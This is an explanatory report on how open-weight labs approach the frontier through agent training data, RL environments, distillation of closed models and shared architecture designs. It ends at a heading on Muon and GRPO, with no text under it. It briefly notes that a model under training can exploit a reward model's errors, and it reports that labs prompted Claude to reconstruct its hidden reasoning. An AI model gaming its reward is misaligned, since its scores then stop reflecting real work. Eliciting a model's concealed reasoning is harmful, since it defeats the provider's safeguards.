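*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a fully open model, finds that fine-tuning on agent data alone makes a model worse at following constraints and reasoning step by step. It also finds that mixing in general examples produces a better agent.

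### How far 100,000 trajectories carry a 32B model

Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on their final set of 100,000 trajectories, and its average score on seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model trained from the same base on public agent data, scored 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of 89 difficult command-line tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 26.2%, up from 7.5%.

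That is a large improvement, but the model remains far from the frontier. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores of 29.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, 52.4% for the open-weight GLM-5 and 53.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these is a leading model today. In Amazon's comparison on the later Terminal-Bench 4.0, even GPT-5.5 scored a fifth as much as Claude Opus 5.5. A model with half of Sonnet 4.6's score on the older version would probably solve very few tasks on the newer one.

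Size explains only part of the distance. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B is slightly smaller than the OpenThoughts-Agent model, which scored 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives the Qwen model's published scores as 77.2% on that benchmark and 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2. Ivison and colleagues measured only 42.7% for the same Qwen model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with their own harness and the default time limits, so test conditions account for some of the gap. Either way, Alibaba's full training produced a much better agent than adding 100,000 public trajectories to an older Qwen model did.

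### Environments as data

For reinforcement learning, a developer supplies environments instead of example answers. Each environment has a task and an automatic check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible, because a program takes very little compute to run and gives the same score every time. A learned reward model only approximates good judgement, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes. A program usually can't check how well a model handles open-ended requests for help.

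Building environments, like building a dataset, involves collecting, balancing, filtering and repairing. For their set, TMAX-13K, Ivison and colleagues had a program choose a subject, a set of skills, a level of difficulty and an imagined user. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then wrote the instruction, the files, the specification for a small virtual computer and the test. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, audited the 14,601 results and found only 7.7% free of problems. In 76.4%, the test was too weak to confirm that the agent had done the task, and in 10.9%, the answer was already on the computer.

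GPT-5.6 Sol repaired most of these, leaving 13,565 environments. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B on each version separately. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier companion test, rose from 49.4% to 59.8% with the unrepaired set and to 65.6% with the repaired one. More than a third of the total gain came from fixing the data.

The team also ran its training method on twelve other sets of environments. Qwen3.5 9B started at 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and finished between 15.9% and 29.6%, depending on the set, with TMAX-13K at the top. The best few sets are too close to rank, and the team had developed the method alongside its own data. But training on the worst set left the model below its starting score, so a good algorithm can't make up for poor environments.

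Difficulty has to suit the model. The method gives a model 32 attempts at each task and learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts. If all 32 have the same result, there is nothing to learn. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of a useful mix is

1 − p³² − (1 − p)³²

At p = 10%, 97% of such groups are useful. The share falls to 28% at p = 1% and to 3% at p = 0.1%. Easy tasks are unhelpful too, because the model solves them every time.

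When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, which rarely succeeds at agent tasks, its score on the 100 SWE-bench tasks fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. Fine-tuning the same model first on a modest set of trajectories gave it enough early successes to learn from, and reinforcement learning then raised its score from 23.7% to 35.7%.

### How much the base model already knows

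All the OpenThoughts-Agent fine-tuning runs started from Qwen3 models, and Raoof and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the base model's contribution. Alibaba had already trained those models on huge amounts of code and mathematics, so the new examples may partly have brought out skills the models already had.

Fine-tuning data that improves one model can harm a stronger one. Ivison and colleagues combined about 327,000 trajectories, mostly from earlier public projects, and fine-tuned two generations of Qwen on them. Qwen3 8B's score on Terminal-Bench Lite rose from 7.3% to 16.4%, while Qwen3.5 9B's fell from 41.9% to 31.3%. The researchers suspect that some of the models that generated the trajectories were too weak to teach the newer model.

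With no extra training, Qwen3-8B scores 0.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Qwen3.5-9B scores 21.0%. That 20-point gain between generations is about as large as the 19-point gain Qwen3-32B got from training on 100,000 trajectories. The gain between generations may also have come mostly from data, but outsiders can't check this.

Some of the skill is present before post-training begins. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested base models on SWE-bench Verified. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 37.7% of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 34.2%. Raoof and colleagues report 29.1% for the fully post-trained Qwen3-32B, though the harnesses differed. A newer base model can therefore match or beat an older post-trained one.

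In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Nvidia researchers Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) directly measured one source of this skill. They gave one of two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model an extra 500 billion tokens of mid-training, mostly whole code repositories, records of proposed changes and build logs, with 10% agent trajectories. They then fine-tuned both copies identically. The extra stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.7% to 64.5% and on the multilingual version from 55.8% to 62.8%.

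In an earlier run with 100 billion tokens, mid-training improved the SWE-bench Verified score by less than a point without the trajectories and by nearly four points with them. Part of what looks like the base model's own ability can therefore come from curated agent data that its developer added earlier.

Worked solutions also help models outside the Qwen family. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 100,000 OpenThoughts examples. Qwen's average score over six tests rose from 34% to 61% and Llama's from 17% to 53%, which halved the gap between them. *CHIMERA* (2026) found that training on one synthetic reasoning dataset improved most scores for two Qwen models and all six scores for a Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1.

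Other comparisons show less even gains:

- *TrajLong* (2026) applied the same agent fine-tuning to two Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B rose from 1.1% to 15.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has only about 3 billion active parameters, rose from 4.5% to 5.6%.
- *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) used the same programming solutions on the raw and finished versions of Qwen3-8B. Even after this training, the raw version remained about 11% behind the finished version that had received none of it.
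- In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable tasks helped Llama 3.2 3B less than Qwen3-4B. The Llama model had already been through instruction training and the Qwen model had not, so it may simply have had less left to gain.

These results make it hard to credit a finished model's score to the last dataset it was trained on. Curated examples clearly add skill, sometimes a lot, but a small lab that starts from Qwen also benefits from the trillions of tokens that Qwen's developers curated for pretraining. Moonshot and DeepSeek pretrain their own large models, so they have to curate their pretraining data themselves.

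*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) suggests that pretraining and fine-tuning need different data. Broad, varied reasoning data worked best in pretraining, while a small set of long, high-quality solutions worked best in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on large sets of mixed quality could cancel the benefit of the reasoning data used in pretraining.

### Is reinforcement learning a better use of compute?

Raoof and colleagues trained an 8B model in two ways. Fine-tuning on 100,000 trajectories gave an average score of 27.4% across seven benchmarks, while fine-tuning on 10,000 trajectories followed by reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks gave 27.9%. The second method did better on Terminal-Bench and worse on SWE-bench Verified, so neither is clearly ahead.

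The two recipes used different amounts of compute. The main reinforcement learning run took about 1,100 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips, while each fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples took 160 GPU-hours on newer ones. A fair comparison would also count the teacher model's compute. According to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), training small models to imitate a large reasoning model takes less compute and works better than reinforcement learning.

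*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) controlled for compute when comparing training on answers with and without written reasoning. One teacher model answered the same prompts both ways. The solutions with reasoning were 5 to 20 times as long, so a developer could instead use the extra compute to train a larger model on short answers. In most cases, the larger model did about as well or better. Reasoning was worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and for models of 7 billion parameters or more. OpenThoughts compared datasets at a fixed model size, so its gains don't account for this extra compute.

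In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how to divide a fixed training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used chess because they could control all the data and check every move. Models learned from human games, trained on written lines of play and then solved puzzles for a reward. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

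Better-pretrained models also performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning led the model to correct moves it had almost never chosen before, so it did more than strengthen moves the model already favored. It also reinforced some wrong moves. These models are tiny, and chess has far fewer options than language, so the 32% figure can't be applied to a large lab's budget.

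Published gains from reinforcement learning may also be overstated. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated several comparisons with equal numbers of attempts and excluded contaminated tests. Some well-known gains shrank substantially or disappeared, although the paper concludes overall that the method works.

### What smaller labs can afford

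Reproducing these public experiments is cheap by industry standards. At $2 per GPU-hour, 100 runs like those behind OpenThoughts-Agent would cost about $32,000, excluding the cost of running the teacher model. Training Ivison and colleagues' 9B model took one or two days on eight servers, which would cost roughly $3,000 to $6,000 at the same rate if each server had eight GPUs. Renting the virtual computers for the agent's training tasks would add about $3,150. Larger models cost far more to train, but they can use the same environments.

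The model that writes the tasks may not need to be stronger than the one trained on them. Qwen3.5 9B generated and repaired 3,100 environments, and training on them raised its own Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 20.5% to 27.3%, which is most of the gain from training on TMAX-13K. Ivison and colleagues suggest that writing a problem can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku.

Data written by human experts is much more expensive. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes companies such as Mercor and Surge hiring lawyers to draft securities filings, consultants to write market research and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. He also says the industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions,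 but he cites no source for either figure.

Suppose 300 experts each spend 100 hours on one skill at $80 an hour. That skill would cost $2.4 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. A hundred such skills would cost $240 million. That would be a serious expense for a lab with a tenth of a frontier company's computing budget, but a small part of the billions that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data. On this reasoning, smaller labs should come closest to the frontier in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the work and models can write the tasks. They should trail further behind in professional work that only experts can judge.

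## How much do open-weight models owe to the outputs of stronger models?

A lab that can't afford hundreds of human experts can collect a stronger model's answers instead. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel uses this shortcut to argue that data drives AI progress in general. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Open-weight developers and other laggards get to within months of the frontier.
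2. A laggard can copy data through a public programming interface (API) by collecting a stronger model's outputs. It can't copy training tricks, small changes to architecture or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) in this way.
3. If those hidden methods drove most progress, catching up would be harder than it is.
4. Therefore, data drives most progress.

Patel takes the speed of catch-up from Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag, but the measured lag is longer under stricter rules and on private tests. A longer lag weakens Patel's argument because it gives a trailing lab more time to work out the methods for itself.

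### Other ways to catch up

Labs can learn few training methods from an API, but they also learn them from papers, downloadable weights, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, though the team may have used only half as much compute. DeepMind had not yet published its model, so the team could hardly have distilled it.

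Reasoning models spread quickly too. Several labs built their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Ho has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. This example is less clear-cut because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, but every lab could learn from the announcement alone that the approach worked.

Ho doubts that borrowed methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Rich labs can also borrow from poor ones, and a lab that learns of a new method still needs perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu still use most of their compute for experiments, so copying evidently hasn't spared them the work of finding out what succeeds. These are good reasons to doubt that copying methods can close the gap, but they don't rule out that a lab copies methods and remains several months behind.

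Fast releases, rather than copying, may partly explain why the lag is short. In his Interconnects essay on GLM-5.3, Lambert guesses that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this is probably the largest reason that Chinese labs stay near the frontier. Skilled labs may also find similar improvements independently. Replying to Patel on the Dwarkesh website, Lambert describes frontier research as a long series of tweaks to complicated recipes. If so, a lab that is behind may be able to stay close by finding enough good tweaks of its own, even if they differ from its rival's.

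Data doesn't spread as easily as Patel's argument suggests. API users can see a model's answers but not its pretraining corpus, its reinforcement learning environments or the scoring guides that experts wrote for it. A lab that is behind may be able to buy some of these. Lambert has heard from many sources that American data companies sell to Chinese labs, possibly including the same environments that frontier labs use, though he is unsure how much they sell. Data could therefore be the main cause of progress even if distillation contributes only a little to catching up.

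Fast catch-up is some evidence for Patel's conclusion, but only to the extent that it would be less likely if methods drove progress. If it had a 90% chance of happening with data as the main driver and a 60% chance with methods, someone who began undecided between the two would raise the probability of data only from 50% to 60%. Patel's later pretraining experiment with Han did not examine how one lab catches up with another, so it doesn't strengthen this argument.

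### What DeepSeek-R1's students learned

How much distillation helps is a separate question. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs. Four of these started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI lists their scores on MATH, GPQA Diamond and AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
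|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student, with 1.5B parameters, keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. On GPQA, where every question has four options and guessing would score about 25%, it keeps about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing, while the 32B student keeps about four fifths. Testing only on MATH would therefore suggest that distilling a model into a much smaller one loses little of its ability.

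The table understates the size gap between the 32B student and its teacher, R1. R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total, all of which can store knowledge. This may help explain why the student trails R1 by more on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge, than on MATH. Part of the students' scores also comes from Alibaba's pretraining, as with the OpenThoughts models.

The training set was small, with 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each. That is about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on the text of these examples, although Epoch AI describes the process as distillation in the strict sense, with access to R1's token probabilities. An outsider could collect the same kind of text from any model that displays its reasoning.

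### The accusations of 2026

The best-documented claim that Chinese labs distil closed models on a large scale comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs without permission.

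| Lab | Exchanges | Abilities and uses targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic attributes the accounts to the labs with high confidence, citing IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it.

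Closed models usually hide their full reasoning, so some labs have tried to recover it through prompts. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The OpenThoughts experiments showed that reasoning is particularly valuable for training a student model.

None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. China's commerce ministry later said similar claims by American officials had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

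Other accusations came before and after Anthropic's. On 12 February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to get round its geographic restrictions, Fox News reported. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign, which it linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day. An ordinary heavy user might have as many, so a company has to look across accounts to detect the pattern.

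Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity up to August. The company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based labs, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to make these accusations, and it uses them to argue for export controls on chips. Outsiders can't inspect the account records. But Chinese researchers have openly described smaller projects of the same kind. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to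 write training material in languages other than Chinese.

The documents are strong evidence that distillation is common, but they don't show how much it improved the best Chinese models, and people with inside knowledge disagree. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

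### From exchanges to compute saved

Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming at least 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its students. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He concludes that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The fine-tuning set he helped build for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a set ten times that size would be reasonable.

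Both estimates could be too high. An agent's request often repeats the whole conversation so far, so the amount of new text may be much smaller. MiniMax presumably also discarded many answers.

Lambert calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but the number alone doesn't show that. By his own figures, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that transferred so much of R1's skill to its student models. Better reasons to expect a small effect are that DeepSeek's model was already far stronger than those students, and that DeepSeek used some of the exchanges for grading and for rewording sensitive answers.

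Ho estimates how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of skills by looking for student models that keep roughly 95% of their teacher's performance, such as OpenAI's mini models. Judging by their speed, these may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The smaller models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require recalling facts. Ho also cites Olmo 3, which matched or beat similar models with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so that figure is an upper limit on what distillation saved.

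He tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a lab needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. If it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 4, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as if it had two fifths. It would still need another factor of 2.5 to match its rival.

Only part of even a saving that large would help close the gap, because the leaders use distillation too. Frontier labs train their smaller models on outputs from their larger ones, some of which they never release. Lambert suggests that this helped Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet overtake the larger Opus for a time, so a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Unlike the leader, an outside lab benefits from somebody else having paid to train the teacher. But it can learn only from models it can access, and Ho points out that frontier labs could reserve their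 best models for themselves or selected customers.

### What a lab still has to do itself

In his mid-2026 bets for Interconnects, Lambert predicts that changes to distillation, including new regulation, won't decide the balance between open and closed models. His main reason is that in reinforcement learning, generating a model's own attempts at each task takes most of the compute, and a stronger model's attempts can't replace them. A lab therefore needs its own chips, environments and software for running them at scale. He notes that Chinese labs' published research shows excellent infrastructure for this.

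Lambert describes how labs usually use distillation in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. A lab collects prompts in an area where its model is weak, gets a frontier model's answers and uses them for mid-training or a first round of fine-tuning. It then generates and filters more examples and does extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation helps most when a lab starts training its model in a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. Distillation has contributed a smaller share of the final performance as labs have expanded the later stages.

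Both OpenThoughts projects found that the strongest model may not be the best teacher. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 to have been trained on its outputs, although their successors could have been.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Millidge (2026) goes further and argues that Chinese labs could manage without distillation. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, without giving it worked solutions. It learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. A lab can also have its own model attempt each problem many times, then fine-tune it on the successful attempts. Millidge says the usual bottleneck is building varied environments with reliable checks, which a lab has to do for itself. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that he says also prefers distilling from models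 to hiring experts because distilling is much cheaper.

A few distilled examples can still be valuable when the student rarely succeeds on its own. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, collecting one correct solution takes 1,000 attempts on average. A teacher that succeeds half the time needs two. Once the student has learned from enough of these solutions to succeed regularly, reinforcement learning can improve it further. Raoof and colleagues' 8B agent, for example, improved under reinforcement learning only after fine-tuning. Distillation can therefore make reinforcement learning far more productive even if it adds little to the final score directly. Large models that already solve some of the problems need this help less.

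Stronger models can also contribute to reinforcement learning by grading a weaker model's attempts or writing tasks for it. Anthropic says that the labs used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers may ask a model to write tens of thousands of tasks. Lambert doubts that grading mattered much, because the numbers were small and using the strongest models throughout a training run would cost too much. Writing tasks is a more plausible contribution but not an essential one, since Ivison and colleagues' 9B model could make useful environments for itself.

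### Measures against distillation

American companies have tried to make their models' outputs harder to collect and less useful for training. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped displaying Gemini's for the same reason. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect coordinated accounts and prompts meant to draw out reasoning. It shares what it finds with other labs and cloud providers, and has tightened identity checks for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which distillers exploited most. It is also developing ways to make outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

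These defences are difficult because other labs can train their models on any answer good enough to sell. Resellers make this harder by mixing a lab's requests with those of unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. In August, Lambert mentioned a new paper that describes simple ways to extract frontier models' hidden reasoning, and wondered why American labs had not fixed the weakness before asking the government for help.

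The US government has relied mostly on accusations and diplomacy. In April, the White House accused China of campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, in a memo quoted by ASIS International. The State Department then told its embassies and consulates to draw attention to the issue abroad, according to an analysis from Fudan University. In July, American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

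The law has changed more slowly. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and in November Reuters noted that distillation was not illegal. The US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres but does not restrict their access to model outputs.

### Has the crackdown had any effect?

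The clearest sign of an effect so far is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that the company had planned to release in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). This is one anonymous account of a delay with more than one cause, and large training runs often fall behind schedule. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

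Counts of blocked traffic are harder to interpret. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. That is about twelve times the number it reported for a different group of labs in February. The increase may be because labs were trying harder or because Anthropic got better at catching them.

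The only available estimate of what a complete cut-off would do comes from DeepSeek researchers quoted in the same article. In October, they put their lag behind the best American models at roughly three to six months and thought it could grow to nine without distillation. On that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, that is equivalent to having about 1.8 to 3.2 times as much compute, and somewhat more if frontier labs also keep enlarging their training runs. This roughly agrees with his separate estimate that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, although there is little evidence for either estimate.

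Cutting labs off completely from stronger models' outputs would be hard, and the labs would have substitutes. Millidge thinks China has plenty of experts who could write the data instead, at a higher price. The blog Interconnected expects a temporary setback, worst for independent labs, because large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. Labs can also learn from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are public. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling itself but used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's skill may have reached Thinking Machines, an American competitor, through Kimi.

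## How much of the architecture and training method is new?

Open-weight labs also reuse one another's designs, and do so far more openly than they reuse model outputs. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with a detailed report on how it built the model. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, Moonshot then enlarged V3's design to make Kimi K2, and Zhipu built a later DeepSeek invention into GLM-5. The same few parts recur in most of these models, and most of the parts have a known inventor.

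### Many small experts

Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. Attention collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that single network with many, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This lets a developer add parameters, which store knowledge, without adding much computation per token. Experts don't specialise in recognisable subjects such as law or chemistry, and the tokens in a single sentence pass through many combinations of them.

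Google researchers were using mixture-of-experts models years before DeepSeek existed. In January 2024, DeepSeek published a version with many small experts instead of a few large ones, plus shared experts that process every token. The engineering blog codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that without a shared expert, each expert would have to learn the same common operations, because a token sent to one expert can't use another. DeepSeek reported that a 16-billion-parameter model of this kind, trained on the same corpus as its ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, matched it with about 40% of the computation. Alibaba dropped the shared expert in Qwen3 without saying why, so it may not be essential.

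Moonshot then found that a model using 1 expert in 8 needed 1.69 times as much training compute to reach the same loss as one using 1 in 48, the fraction Moonshot chose for K2. Using a smaller fraction of the experts takes more memory, because every expert has to be loaded, even those the router rarely picks.

Routers tend to send more tokens to a few experts, which then learn more and get even more tokens, while others learn nothing. DeepSeek-V3 corrects this by adding a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the bias goes up by a fixed amount if the expert got too few tokens and down by the same amount if it got too many. With the 896 experts of Kimi K3, fixed steps either overshoot or take too long. Moonshot instead uses the latest batch to calculate the bias that would have sent each expert the same number of tokens, which is 1 in 56.

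### Compressed and sparse attention

A layer runs many attention heads in parallel. Each head computes a key and a value for every token, compares a new token's query with all the earlier keys, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. To avoid recomputing old keys and values for each new token, the model keeps them in memory. This KV cache grows with every token and becomes the main memory bottleneck in long conversations.

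DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. MLA stores one compressed vector per token, from which every head can rebuild its own key and value. According to codepointer, with Kimi K3's dimensions, MLA needs 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, about 43 times less than the 49,152 bytes ordinary attention would need.

Few developers would choose ordinary attention today, so the 43-fold reduction overstates the practical gain. Of the 101 models in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 65 use grouped-query attention or a close relative. This older Google design has several heads share the same keys and values. With eight groups and the same dimensions, grouped-query attention would store 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 576 for MLA, so MLA's cache is only 3.6 times smaller. DeepSeek reported that V2's cache was 93.3% smaller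 than its previous flagship's, but part of that saving came from storing each number with fewer bits.

MLA suits a model that reads a short question and writes a long answer, but it suits agents less well because their tools keep returning long outputs, which the model must read while attending to everything that came before. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) explains that expanding MLA's compressed vectors takes a lot of memory, while working on them directly can take 3.4 times as many operations per token.

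DeepSeek's solution was sparse attention, introduced in V3.2. A small network called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the attention layer then reads only the highest-scoring ones, typically 2,048. In a text of about a million tokens, that is 1 in 512. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, though its calculations are much simpler. All the tokens also stay in memory, because the indexer may select different ones for the next query. Sparse attention therefore mainly saves computation, whereas MLA mainly saves memory.

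In September 2025, DeepSeek tested sparse attention by training an experimental version of V3.2 with a recipe as close as possible to its predecessor's, so that attention was the main difference. The new model was about as capable as the old one. Its score fell from 80.7% to 79.9% on GPQA Diamond and rose from 88.4% to 89.3% on the 2025 AIME. DeepSeek also cut its prices by more than half.

### Kimi Delta Attention

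Linear attention avoids the growing cache altogether. Each head keeps a table of fixed size, S, and adds every new token to it:

S_new = S_old + k vᵀ

Here k is the token's key and v is its value. Both are lists of 128 numbers in Kimi K3, so S is a 128-by-128 table. The head reads from the table by multiplying it by a query, which takes the same amount of work at token ten as at token one million.

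The drawback is interference. After 128 tokens some keys must overlap, and a query then gets back a blend of several values. A series of researchers worked on this before Moonshot did. DeltaNet erases what the table already holds under a key before writing the new value. Gated DeltaNet also lets the whole table fade over time, using the forget gate from the old LSTM networks. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each row of the table its own rate of fading. For each new token, a head does the following:

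1. It fades each of the 128 rows at a rate that depends on the token.
2. It looks up what the table now returns for the token's key and removes some or all of it.
3. It writes the token's value under that key.

Moonshot compared KDA with Gated DeltaNet on three artificial tasks: reversing a sequence, recalling the value that belongs to a key, and tracking a stack of items. KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On the first two tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps.

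Even with these repairs, a fixed table can't reliably return an exact word from far back. Moonshot therefore adds one MLA layer for every three KDA layers. It settled on this ratio with Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter test model from October 2025. At K3's maximum length of about a million tokens, ordinary attention in all 93 layers would need around 4.8 terabytes of cache for one conversation. MLA in every layer would need 112 gigabytes, and K3's hybrid of KDA and MLA needs 29. By codepointer's calculation, the hybrid's fixed tables take up more memory than MLA would on texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens.

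Other labs have built similar hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combined Gated DeltaNet with full attention in September 2025, a month before Kimi Linear. Raschka counts 15 models that mix attention with layers of this family. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, among seven designs from 2026, the median model uses full attention in a quarter of its layers. Labs may be copying each other's ratio, or finding the same one by experiment.

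### Muon and GRPO

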